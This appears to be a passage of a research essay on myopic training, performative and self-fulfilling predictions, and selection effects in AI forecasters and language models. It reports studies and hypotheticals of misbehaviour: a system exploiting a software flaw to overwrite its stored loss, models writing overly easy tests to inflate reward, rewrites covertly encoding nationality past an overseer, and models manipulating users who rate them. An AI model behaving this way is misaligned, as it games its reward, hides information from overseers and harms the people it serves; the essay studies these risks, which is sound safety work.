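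A stop-gradient can be narrower than either. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. A player who treats the opponent's strategy as fixed ignores the advantage of being known never to swerve. This blocks one channel of influence, but the player could still plan years ahead in every other respect.

Because of these differences, the credit argument gives a reason to expect myopia across questions, but does not establish whether a forecaster also ignores its effect on the present question. That depends on whether training treats the present outcome as a recorded number and on what the network has learned to do internally.

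### Shared weights and rival models

In the station example, different weights produced the morning and evening forecasts, but in a real network many weights contribute to both. A weight that makes the morning forecast more alarming might also make the network more confident of a quiet evening. The evening update could then strengthen that weight more than the morning update weakens it, and the network would accidentally learn to exaggerate the morning forecast.

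Demski accepts this possibility but considers it fragile, because other weights that predict the quiet evening equally well receive part of the credit. The evening credit also shrinks as the forecasts improve, since a nearly correct forecast leaves little to adjust, while exaggerating still incurs a penalty of 0.1 every morning. Both points depend on the network being able to learn to separate the two answers. That seems likely for a large network with plenty of training, but nobody in the discussion proved it, and Demski listed making the argument precise as an open problem.

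Choosing among whole models is a more serious exception. Suppose a railway tries ten models, each at a different station, and keeps the one with the lowest total loss. A model that exaggerates its forecasts wins, with a loss of 0.8 a day against 1.7 for the models that don't. The railway keeps or rejects each model as a whole, so it doesn't matter which weights inside the model lowered the loss. If all ten models forecast for the same station, the advantage disappears, because one model's exaggerated forecast makes the evening easier to predict for the other nine too, while only that model has the extra loss from exaggerating.

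In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Rubi Hudson lists four ways steering could arise without a gradient through a prediction's effects: a model that searches for the prediction with the best expected score, a model trained on past data that meets new conditions, powerful systems developed by some method without gradients, and selection pressures other than gradient descent, including competition between companies. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, point out a less obvious case of selection. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and release one of them. If they choose by the errors each version made after people began using it, they favour steering even if no gradient rewarded it.

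### A goal that training did not specify

A network might also contain an inner optimiser, a learned search that Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Demski did not think the credit argument ruled this out. Parasites can exploit a simple habit such as exaggerating in the morning, but they may be unable to track a strategy that an intelligent search keeps revising, so the search could receive all the credit. An inner optimiser could also give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term aims.

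Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI safety, described such a case in the comments on the essay. Training might produce a system whose goal is a low number in the part of the computer's memory that stores the loss. For a long time, answering questions well would be the best way to achieve this. Once the system had a good enough model of the computer, it might output a string that exploited a software flaw and let it overwrite the number. This system could be perfectly myopic, with no goal beyond a low loss on its current answer, and still change the world instead of its beliefs. Demski agreed and concluded that myopia might be the weaker condition.

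Evan Hubinger replied that he would be very surprised if training produced such a goal. He expected learned goals to be simple and easy to express in terms of the system's inputs. Evolution, for example, gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, which would have required a far more complicated picture of the world. He made an exception for a system that behaves well in training to pursue another goal later. Dai answered that if the questions were varied enough, a system with simple goals would score slightly worse than one that cared about the stored loss, so long enough training might eventually produce a system that cared about it.

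Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought the goal could change after training. A system might begin by aiming at accurate answers, then learn that accurate answers always match the contents of a certain memory location, and gradually come to aim at that location.

Hubinger's reply has become somewhat weaker since 2019. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated, and possibly when they are being trained, so the required picture of the world is now less far-fetched. But a system could know about the stored loss without caring about it, and none of these comments offered evidence about which goals training produces. Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agency as long as "the rules of the game remain intact", and a system that rewrites its own loss breaks those rules.

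### What past data cannot settle

A predictor with a perfect record on past data could still behave in several different ways after release. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) considers an oracle trained only on historical questions. None of its predictions could have influenced the answers, so the data contain no examples of what to do when a prediction can influence what happens.

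Suppose one oracle reports its honest estimates, and another gives whichever report has the highest expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, the two give identical answers on historical data. But if forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be accurate once released, the score maximiser picks 80% because it is farther from 50%. The honest oracle has no reason to prefer either forecast, so which one it gives depends on something nobody specified.

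Other policies also fit the past perfectly. An oracle that aimed to make as few errors as possible over its lifetime would try to avoid further questions. One that aimed to give as many correct answers as possible would try to attract a rapid stream of easy questions. One that aimed to make its forecasts look accurate in hindsight might make a forecast and then help it come true.

Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting. A score maximiser has to estimate the probabilities and then calculate what to report. In training, that second step never improves the answer, so the simpler policy of reporting the estimates has an advantage. They also consider it plausible that training produces myopia by default. But they think an oracle that ignores all effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by itself, and they knew of no training method that would make it more likely.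 The simplicity argument seems reasonable for a system that only predicts. It is weaker for a general system that already plans for other reasons, since such a system needs little extra machinery to choose its forecasts strategically.

One common suggestion is to keep any prediction used for training secret until its outcome is known, which removes the reward for steering. A commenter in *Can’t we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?* objects that a superintelligent model could work out from first principles that self-fulfilling prophecies exist, even if it never encountered one in training. Secrecy therefore does not remove the model's capacity to steer.

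### Language models after pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have already written. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word, and training then supplies the true next word whatever the model predicted. A model that favoured a dull continuation because dull text is easier to predict would lose accuracy at that word and gain nothing afterwards, since the rest of the document stays as its author wrote it. Demski's argument fits this case best. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further and calls predictive models the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of, because prediction is such a simple objective. Inner alignment means getting a network to pursue the goal it was trained for.

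Reinforcement learning then changes what training rewards. The model writes a whole response or carries out a task, and the final reward strengthens or weakens the steps that led to it. A line of reasoning may look unlikely as text but make the final answer easier to find. This is the same kind of trade as the exaggerated morning forecast, but here developers want the model to make it.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that a model trained only on other people's text can imitate an agent, but that the imitated agent behaves as if it were wrong about the consequences of its actions and about what it will do next. Further training on the model's own outputs can correct both errors, and the paper suggests that this is one way such training makes models more capable. Correcting them also gives the model the coordination over time that pure prediction lacks.

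Researchers disagree about how far training rewards a model for steering the world. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts current leading models with a proposed predictor that developers would not reward for the effects its predictions have after release. Bengio and colleagues claim more specifically that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. This narrower claim is easier to defend, because a model that flatters its judges gets a higher reward, while a model whose answer changes a share price next month gets nothing for it unless that change feeds back into its training. In longer tasks, the reward can depend on more of the consequences of what the model does.

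### Forecasting models trained on resolved questions

Many systems that forecast world events rely on a language model's general training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 guest post by the forecasting company Mantic, reports that the most successful approach in tournaments had been to give an off-the-shelf language model relevant information. Specialised training is now common in research, and nearly all of it uses events whose outcomes are already known because, as *OpenForecaster* explains, waiting weeks for real outcomes would make learning too slow. The project it describes, reported in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions.

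In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search for its own evidence on more than 2,100 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site. Filters hid anything published after each question's cutoff date. The model's calibration improved by 30 to 40%, and it finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model, with a penalty of 0.254 against 0.256.

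These projects use reinforcement learning, but a forecast made in training can't change an event that is already over. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a forecaster's scores from several dates on the same question. That kind of sum would reward the exaggerated morning forecast, but it is harmless there because the questions had already resolved. Such training doesn't show how the model will behave once people act on its forecasts, which is the problem Hudson and Treutlein raised.

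Recent results confirm that the incentive a scoring rule creates doesn't fully determine how a forecaster trained on it behaves. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained copies of one model with five different proper rules, keeping the data and the amount of training the same. All five rules reward the same honest forecasts in theory, but the copy trained on the quadratic rule was best at telling likely events from unlikely ones, while the copy trained on the logarithmic rule was best calibrated. None of the copies could have steered anything, so these differences are only indirect evidence about behaviour after release.

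Overconfidence is weak evidence of steering for a similar reason. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0 or 100%. A score-maximising forecaster with influence over events would often make extreme forecasts too, but the likely cause here is that each event happened only once, so after enough passes over the same questions a model can lower its loss by memorising the outcomes. Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, notes that rewarding a model for a single outcome can also teach it to rationalise that outcome in its reasoning.

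Forecasts can't influence past outcomes, but training on unresolved events removes this protection. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that poses 500 questions a day, stores the forecasts, and rewards them the next evening using the quadratic scoring rule. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days. If such a system published its forecasts, they could affect the outcomes that determine its reward.

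Even then, the result would depend on what each forecast was compared with. Han and colleagues use the algorithm GRPO, which samples several forecasts for the same question, four in their case, and strengthens those that score better than the group's average. Suppose the village website, whose honest forecast was 70%, sampled one forecast of 85% and three of 70%, and published the 85%. The true chance would rise to 74.5%. The expected penalty would be 0.201 for the published forecast and 0.192 for each of the other three, because all four would be scored against the same, more predictable outcome. GRPO would therefore tend to weaken the exaggerated forecast. An algorithm that instead compared its penalty with the 0.210 from occasions when the website had published 70% would strengthen it.

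## Experiments in which learners shift their own data

Gradient training that scores each answer separately rarely rewards a model for making later questions easier, but choosing among whole models can. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with small simulated learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a 2019 workshop, before the paper that founded the study of performative prediction appeared.

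Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's future data caused by its own outputs. A news site's recommendations can drive some readers away or change what the remaining readers like to click. Some of these shifts are welcome. People install collision alarms because the warnings make drivers brake, which prevents some of the crashes the alarms warn about. But if a recommender is supposed to predict readers' tastes and gains accuracy by narrowing them, it has changed the task instead of getting better at it.

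### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve a learner's score. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, that learner would come to behave this way more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves this way.

In the railway example, exaggerating the morning forecast lowers the day's total loss, so there is an incentive to exaggerate. Ordinary gradient training hides this incentive. Trying ten models at ten stations and keeping the best one reveals it, but the railway can select a model that exaggerates only if at least one of the ten happens to do so.

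These distinctions make experiments harder to interpret, because a learner that doesn't steer its data may only be too weak or too briefly trained. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed two tasks so simple that a learner should exploit any incentive its training reveals. In both, a learner can accept a worse score now to make the next round easier. A learner meant to optimize only its score in the current round passes if it doesn't do this.

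### Predicting two random numbers

In each round of the supervised-learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best prediction for each in the current round is zero. The first number always has a variance of 1. The second also varies, unless the learner's previous prediction for the first number was above 0.5. In that case, the second number is exactly zero and easy to predict.

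If the learner predicts *a* for the steady number, its expected loss on that number is 1 + *a*². Suppose the other number's variance is normally 1 as well, and the learner always predicts zero for it:

| Prediction for the steady number | Loss on the steady number | Loss on the other number next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

The bad prediction raises the loss by 0.25 immediately but lowers it by the other number's whole variance a round later, so it reduces total loss in the long run whenever that variance exceeds 0.25.

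Plain gradient training passed this test. The slope of 1 + *a*² is 2*a*, so on average each update moves the prediction back towards zero. This is weaker evidence of short-sightedness than it looks, because the whole benefit appears at 0.5. Moving from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss and brings no benefit, so a gradient method that followed the exact slope of the long-run loss would also stay at zero.

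The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. It regularly replaces the weakest 20% with copies of the strongest 20% and randomly changes some settings, in this case the learning rate. Each learner still trained only on its present loss, and the measure of performance stayed the same. Yet large populations often failed the test by making predictions for the steady number that were less accurate now but made a later round easier. Krueger and colleagues explain that a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that benefits from this, and copying then spreads it.

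### Cooperating with a past self

The reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present round's reward by 0.5, whatever the previous move was, and raises the next round's by 1. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperating benefits any learner that gives the next round more than half the weight of the present one. The learners in the test gave it no weight, so they should have defected. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because it means the learner is influencing its own future circumstances.

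The game is also a better test than the two random numbers because long-run reward rises smoothly with the probability of cooperating, so a method that optimised for the long run could find cooperation by small steps. Learners trained with plain policy gradients still learned to defect. With population-based training, learners often cooperated, and they cooperated more in larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and when copying was more frequent.

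### Two ways selection can reward the future

Krueger and colleagues proposed that cooperation arose under population-based training because a learner's present policy is correlated with its current state. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so it probably faces a cooperative previous move. They proposed this because the evidence counted against another explanation, that population-based training evaluates learners over a longer time scale than their own updates do. The training ranked learners only by their reward in the last round before copying, and cooperation appeared even when copying followed every round.

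A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect is. If a learner has been cooperating with probability *p*, its average reward in any one round is

*p* − 0.5*p* − 0.5 = (*p* − 1)/2.

A learner that cooperates 90% of the time earns −0.05 on average, and one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.45. In any given round, though, either learner earns 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating. Gradient training favours defecting because it compares moves within a learner, whereas copying favours cooperating because it compares whole learners, each in the circumstances it has created. More frequent copying gives selection more chances to undo the gradient's shift towards defecting.

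Krueger and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with five cooperating learners, leaving out gradient updates. One of them switches to defecting, and after every round a copy of the best learner replaces the worst. Continuing their example for a few rounds gives these rewards:

| Round | Learner A | Learner B | Other three | Copying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperates: 0 | 0 | A replaces B |
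| 2 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: 0.5 | 0 | B replaces A |
| 3 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: −0.5 | 0 | A cooperator replaces A |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −0.5 | 0 | A cooperator replaces A |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −0.5 | 0 | A cooperator replaces B |

Defection spreads briefly by exploiting past cooperation, then dies out. A lone cooperator among defectors earns −1 in its first round and disappears at once, so this kind of selection preserves cooperation more easily than it creates it. That may partly explain why large populations fail more often, since more of their members are fairly cooperative from the start.

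To separate the two mechanisms, the researchers tried algorithms that had only one of them. They replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient learner, which adjusted the inner learner to maximise its total reward over one or more rounds. Cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one round, so a longer time scale can be enough by itself to produce it.

For correlation alone, they used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. Their version averaged each action's immediate rewards, ignored later ones, and chose the action with the higher average, except in 10% of rounds, when it explored at random. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an algorithm that repeats its preferred action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting,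 which earns −0.5. When a few exploratory defections make defecting look better, the algorithm switches to defecting, its rewards fall, and it switches back.

In three of the five runs shown in the paper's main text, Q-learning kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. This happened only when the researchers gave the algorithm one invented record of defecting after a defection and began the game as if it had just cooperated. It always learned to defect without this start, while 10 of 30 runs with it ended in cooperation. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the first experiments from 3,000 to 50,000 rounds. Q-learning is therefore a much more fragile example of far-sighted behaviour than population-based training.

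Economists found a similar effect between separate learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two Q-learning algorithms playing a prisoner's dilemma. When the gains from cooperation were large enough, the algorithms cooperated in irregular, recurring cycles, although neither remembered past moves, which it would need to do to punish a defector. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Banchio and Mantegazza later proved that the two algorithms become coupled in this way at moderate rates of random exploration. The effect disappears above a certain rate, which is consistent with it depending on correlation, because random moves break the link between one action and the next.

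The population-based results are the clearest case so far of selection producing control. Each learner updates only on its present reward, and the copying step compares only rewards that learners have already received, so nothing in the process has to simulate the future. In Wentworth's terms, this is a search in the territory. But the learners that survive are those whose past behaviour left them in favourable circumstances, and they keep giving up a little reward each round to maintain those circumstances.

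### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each round. If there are more learners than rounds between copying steps, each learner reaches the next comparison without returning to an environment it has influenced.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating learner then pays 0.5 and whichever learner arrives next gains 1. Suppose the population cooperates half the time on average. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time now earns

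0.5 − 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.45,

while one that cooperates 10% of the time earns −0.05. Rotation has exactly reversed their scores, so selection now favours the defector. The ten railway models at a single station illustrated the same principle.

Rotation brought cooperation down to nearly the level of plain training in most settings and made Q-learning defect in every run. It worked less well with only ten learners and copying after every round, where cooperation still reached about 20%.

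### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the same thing could happen in a less artificial task by building a simple model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the reader will click, and the site puts that article at the top. The network then trains on the reader's actual click. The reader's type becomes slightly more interested in articles like the one at the top, while other types' interests don't change. A type that likes the articles it is shown also becomes more likely to return.

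Both changes can make clicks easier to predict. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and compared ordinary training with a version that replaced the least accurate fifth of the learners with copies of the most accurate fifth every ten steps. All the learners in a trial started with identical readers, but each had its own copy of the site, so their audiences could become different over time.

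Copying made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the audience change faster, and readers' interests change faster and further. In a typical run, one type of reader took over the audience within a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might change its readers more just because it is better at finding articles they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. The learners trained with copying caused more drift than the others only above about 60% accuracy, and caused less below it. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The comparison supports their view that copying favours drift, but it can't fully separate skill at recommending from steering readers, because drift itself makes accuracy easier to achieve.

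Here, rotation didn't noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training, and it made ordinary training less effective. Copies of the prisoner's dilemma have the same rules and differ only in the last move, but the simulated audiences develop different tastes, so a network that moves between them has to keep adjusting. This is a serious limitation for real platforms, whose users in different places are never identical, even at the start.

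The simulation can't show that recommendations change real readers, because the researchers wrote that change into its rules. Krueger and colleagues call it "an extremely crude representation of reality" and say that their results hold only if the audience starts out fairly evenly mixed and loyalty changes faster than interests. Their results are evidence that, when recommendations can change an audience, choosing among whole models can change it more than training each model separately.

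### Later experiments with language models

The prisoner's dilemma test evaluates a way of learning, so it is hard to apply to a language model that has already been trained. A model that cooperates when given the rules in a prompt may only be imitating far-sighted players in its training text. Fine-tuning the model on the game, with rewards only for the current round, would be a fairer test.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *MONA*. They gave language models two-step tasks in which the first step could make it easier to score well on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning credited the first step with rewards from the second. Their alternative, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewarded each step separately, and the reward could include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step seemed.

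In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The short-sighted version had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. A developer who compared the two models only by measured reward would have picked the one that wrote worse code.

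Another task required a model to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described an English applicant's finances more critically than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, then used that tone to decide on the loan. The short-sighted model did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality in the application didn't affect its decisions.

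This protection disappeared when the researchers based the overseer's approval on outcomes. They let a frozen model make the loan decision from each rewritten application and rewarded the rewrite according to the result. The rewrites soon encoded nationality in their tone again. As in population-based training, a reward for a single step can still encourage steering if it depends on the step's consequences. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends another of these experiments, conjectures that safety declines steadily as approval depends more on outcomes, but leaves a systematic test to future work.

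Short-sighted training also doesn't help when a single answer can influence the reward, as when a model flatters the person grading it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate the users into approving. Even when only a very small minority could be manipulated, the models could learn to recognise these users and behave harmfully only towards them, so a developer who checked average behaviour might miss the harm.

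Other experiments repeatedly train language models on their own outputs. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and used each model's writing to train the next. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth round or later, its score was at least 15 points out of 100 higher than in the first model with the trait. When models trained on documents written by their predecessors, this happened in only 12 of 270 runs, and most traits stayed the same or faded.

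The few increases in ordinary fine-tuning were fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished by the sixth round when the first model had learned from 26. When the trait grew, the text often deteriorated, and one model scored nearly the maximum for optimism with answers that were mostly lucky emojis.

Traits grew reliably only under continual preference training. In each round the researchers trained the latest model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model, as if users always liked the newer version better. When they restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly disappeared. Roe and colleagues conclude that limiting continual training may be an effective defence.

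These experiments measured whether a trait persists, whereas Krueger and colleagues tested whether a model would give up performance now for easier data later. The experiments suggest that a model's influence on its own training data is usually too weak to amplify a trait unless something keeps selecting for it. In the preference experiments, the researchers did the selecting by always marking the newer model's answers as better. Real users might also select for a trait they enjoy, such as flattery, but they would probably stop well before the answers turned into emojis.

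## Whether a predictor needs a model of itself to make self-fulfilling predictions

The remedies discussed so far change how developers train predictors or choose between them. Developers could instead limit what a predictor knows. A forecaster that doesn't know its forecasts are published can't plan to influence anyone with them, so it might never aim for a self-fulfilling answer.

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), Steven Byrnes proposed building a predictor whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". It would learn by filling in missing parts of data, such as text from the internet. If it read news about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, it would not conclude that the project was itself, even if it was running on that computer. Byrnes argued that manipulation and self-preservation were out of the question for a system that didn't know it physically existed.

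### The dualist predictor

*The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019) says that developers might get something like this without trying. Maxwell supposes that the Predict-O-Matic, a fictional prediction machine from a story by Demski, is a "dualist", after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. Its world model may include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts are usually right, but the system treats that machine like any other object and doesn't connect it with its own computation.

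Maxwell thought ordinary training would lead to this because a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself just as it does in any other data. People have brains, but they still have to study neuroscience to learn how brains work.

Maxwell also pointed out that a predictor can't use its answer as evidence while it is working that answer out. Suppose a stock analyst expects Acme's shares to stay overvalued for another month. Before publishing this forecast, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell, and looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. That check is an extra step, and Maxwell saw no reason why plain prediction would include it.

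### Would training produce one?

Evan Hubinger disagreed because training tends to favour simple networks, and a network that has both a way of making predictions and a separate description of it stores the same information twice. A simpler network would use its own machinery whenever it had to predict itself, and Hubinger thought this amounted to having a self. Maxwell answered that someone can assume all staplers work alike without believing they are all the same stapler. This is a good reply because a network could reuse its machinery to predict similar systems without identifying any of them as itself.

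Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, objected that if developers train a predictor on live forecasts that affect the outcomes, a network that accounts for its own influence will predict more accurately, and training will keep it. Maxwell replied that he had meant training on fixed records, where this advantage doesn't exist. Live training can push forecasts towards fixed points even if it gives no credit for steering, so a network that faced many different questions might well learn to calculate those fixed points.

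Recent experiments give Maxwell some support. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 language models behaved in nine kinds of test, then asked the models to predict their own behaviour. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only 0.24 with what they did, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28.

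The models did treat questions about themselves differently, though. They gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So they weren't dualists in the strict sense, but being the system in question biased them in their own favour without giving them better information.

Other findings suggest the opposite. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that learned from examples of insecure code and could then state that its code was insecure, without being trained to say so. It also cites an experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, even after the other models had trained on records of it. Some researchers attribute such results to the fact that a model best predicts models similar to it, and none is more similar to it than itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness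 in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models have an advantage in predicting themselves, but not that this shows awareness of their own processing. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence mixed.

### Self-fulfilling forecasts without a self

Even a perfect dualist can make self-fulfilling forecasts, as the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy showed with a simple model in the discussion of Maxwell's post. A predictor repeatedly announces one of two outcomes, A or B. A happens 99% of the time when the predictor announces it, and B happens every time the predictor announces it. The predictor assumes that its announcements change nothing and that A has some fixed, unknown probability, which it estimates from past outcomes by Bayes' rule. It chooses each announcement at random according to its current estimate.

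If the predictor announces A with probability *m*, A happens with probability 0.99*m*, slightly less often than predicted. Its estimate therefore keeps falling until it always announces B. This happens without the predictor comparing how likely each announcement is to come true.

Kosoy's result concerns the very long run. If the predictor gives every past outcome equal weight, halving its average estimate takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many outcomes as it has already counted. If it instead based each estimate on a large batch of recent outcomes, the estimate would halve every 69 batches. The predictor ends up always announcing B only because B never fails. If A failed 2% of the time and B 1%, the predictor would end up announcing A one time in three.

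Demski gave a more everyday example in the same discussion, in which someone often asks a predictor what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the predictor learns the new pattern, and its next forecasts strengthen that pattern. The same drift occurs in repeated retraining. Demski added that a predictor that predicted the drift would "jump ahead" and forecast something close to its end point. The movement towards a fixed point would then happen inside the predictor's computation instead of in the world, although less reliably than in a deliberate search.

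### Belief in a reliable forecaster

In a follow-up post, Maxwell described three ways a dualist predictor could still make self-fulfilling forecasts. The most important requires only that the predictor believe some forecaster is nearly always right.

Suppose a predictor supplies the newspaper's forecasts in the bank-run example but doesn't know that it does. It knows how depositors react to the published figure, and that the newspaper's figures have been very accurate. To estimate the chance of a run, it has to work out what the newspaper will print. It first considers 30%. If the newspaper printed that, the chance of a run would be 24.6%, so the newspaper would be wrong, which seems unlikely given its record. The predictor then tries 24.6%, but printing that would lower the chance to 19.5%. It keeps adjusting the figure until it reaches 10%, where the printed figure matches the chance of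 a run. It answers 10%, the newspaper prints it, and the forecast is correct.

Let *p* be the printed figure and *q* the chance of a run. The predictor's information about depositors implies *q* = *f*(*p*), and its assumption that the printed figure is accurate implies *q* = *p*. Both equations hold only at the fixed points, which are 10%, 60% and 90%. The predictor finds one of these points without any information that it influences the outcome, and without the goal of making the outcome predictable.

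Which one it finds depends on how it searches. Revising the story step by step leads to 10% or 90%, depending on the starting figure, just as monthly retraining did. If the predictor instead picked a story at random, weighted by plausibility, and if it considered every printed figure equally likely beforehand and expected the newspaper's errors to be tiny, it would choose a figure near 60% about half the time, near 90% about 31% of the time, and near 10% about 19%. Figures near 60% are chosen most often because the printed figure and the true chance stay close over a wider range there.

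Maxwell wasn't sure every search would succeed. A change that makes the forecast match the outcome can also make the outcome a less plausible reaction to the forecast, so a search that makes only small improvements might get stuck. But stories in which the trusted forecaster is right are among the most plausible, and he expected a good search to find them.

The forecast fulfils itself only if the predictor's answer reaches the public, or if the newspaper's own system gives the same answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the second possibility. Predictors with similar training may give similar answers, so one predictor could settle on a forecast that is self-fulfilling for all of them, even if nobody reads that predictor's output.

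A wrong belief about the forecaster can become true in the same way. Maxwell gave his prize to the commenter Bunthut, who imagined a predictor that is a box on someone's desk. The predictor falsely believes that this box always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. If the answer is low, they will neglect the digital copies and keep more on paper, which takes paperclips. The predictor works out that the box would give the lowest self-fulfilling figure, and gives that figure because it will be correct. It therefore behaves exactly like a system that aims to produce paperclips, though it has no such aim.

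Byrnes considered a similar danger, that a self-unaware oracle might believe the oracle in Mexico was manipulative, but dismissed it as a "bizarrely specific modeling error". The error is less bizarre for a language model, because web text contains many stories about manipulative AI. Tice and colleagues designed their test to measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, and when the model is itself the assistant, its prediction is also its behaviour. Their models behaved much better after training on text about well-behaved AI. This loop is shorter than the newspaper's because no reader has to react, but it also requires no special self-knowledge, only a general theory of AI assistants, which is roughly what Blandfort and Pawar found in models.

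### Simulations and repeated questions

Maxwell's two other scenarios apply the response function repeatedly. In one, the predictor simulates the Predict-O-Matic, the simulated machine simulates another, and so on until the bottom one runs out of computing power. The machine above it forecasts what would happen after that failure, the next one up forecasts the reaction to that forecast, and each further level applies the function again. If the bottom machine defaulted to 50% for the bank run, ten levels would bring the answer down to 11.6%, the same as ten monthly updates.

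Maxwell wrote that every level brings the forecast closer to a fixed point, but this isn't true for strongly self-defeating forecasts. In the invented election, each corrected forecast missed by more than the last, so each level would make the forecast worse.

In the remaining scenario, people keep asking the same question because the answer keeps changing. Each time, the predictor receives new data that include its last answer and people's reaction to it. This repeats until its answer stops changing. Two predictors without models of themselves could reach stable answers in the same way if each received the other's forecasts.

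### Existence, effects and choice

People who debate this question often confuse three properties a predictor can have: knowing that it exists, knowing that its output has effects, and choosing an output for its effects. A predictor can have the first without the second, or the second without the third.

A language model might correctly model itself as an AI system running in a data centre, but predict that its forecasts will go into a sealed archive. Its model of itself would then leave out the effects of its output. The forecasts could still cause a bank run if somebody published them.

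A railway forecaster might know that an alarming morning forecast would leave the station quiet and predictable in the evening, and still publish its honest estimate for the morning. It knows about its effects but doesn't choose its forecast to bring them about. The newspaper's score-maximising forecaster has all three properties, since it announces that a run is certain because the announcement makes the run more likely.

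The properties also don't build on one another in order. The paperclip predictor knows that the box's answers have effects and selects an answer by working through those effects, but it doesn't know that the box is itself. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes how a learner can construct self-fulfilling prophecies from a model of itself. Such a model is therefore one way to produce these prophecies, but Kosoy's predictor produces them with none of the three properties.

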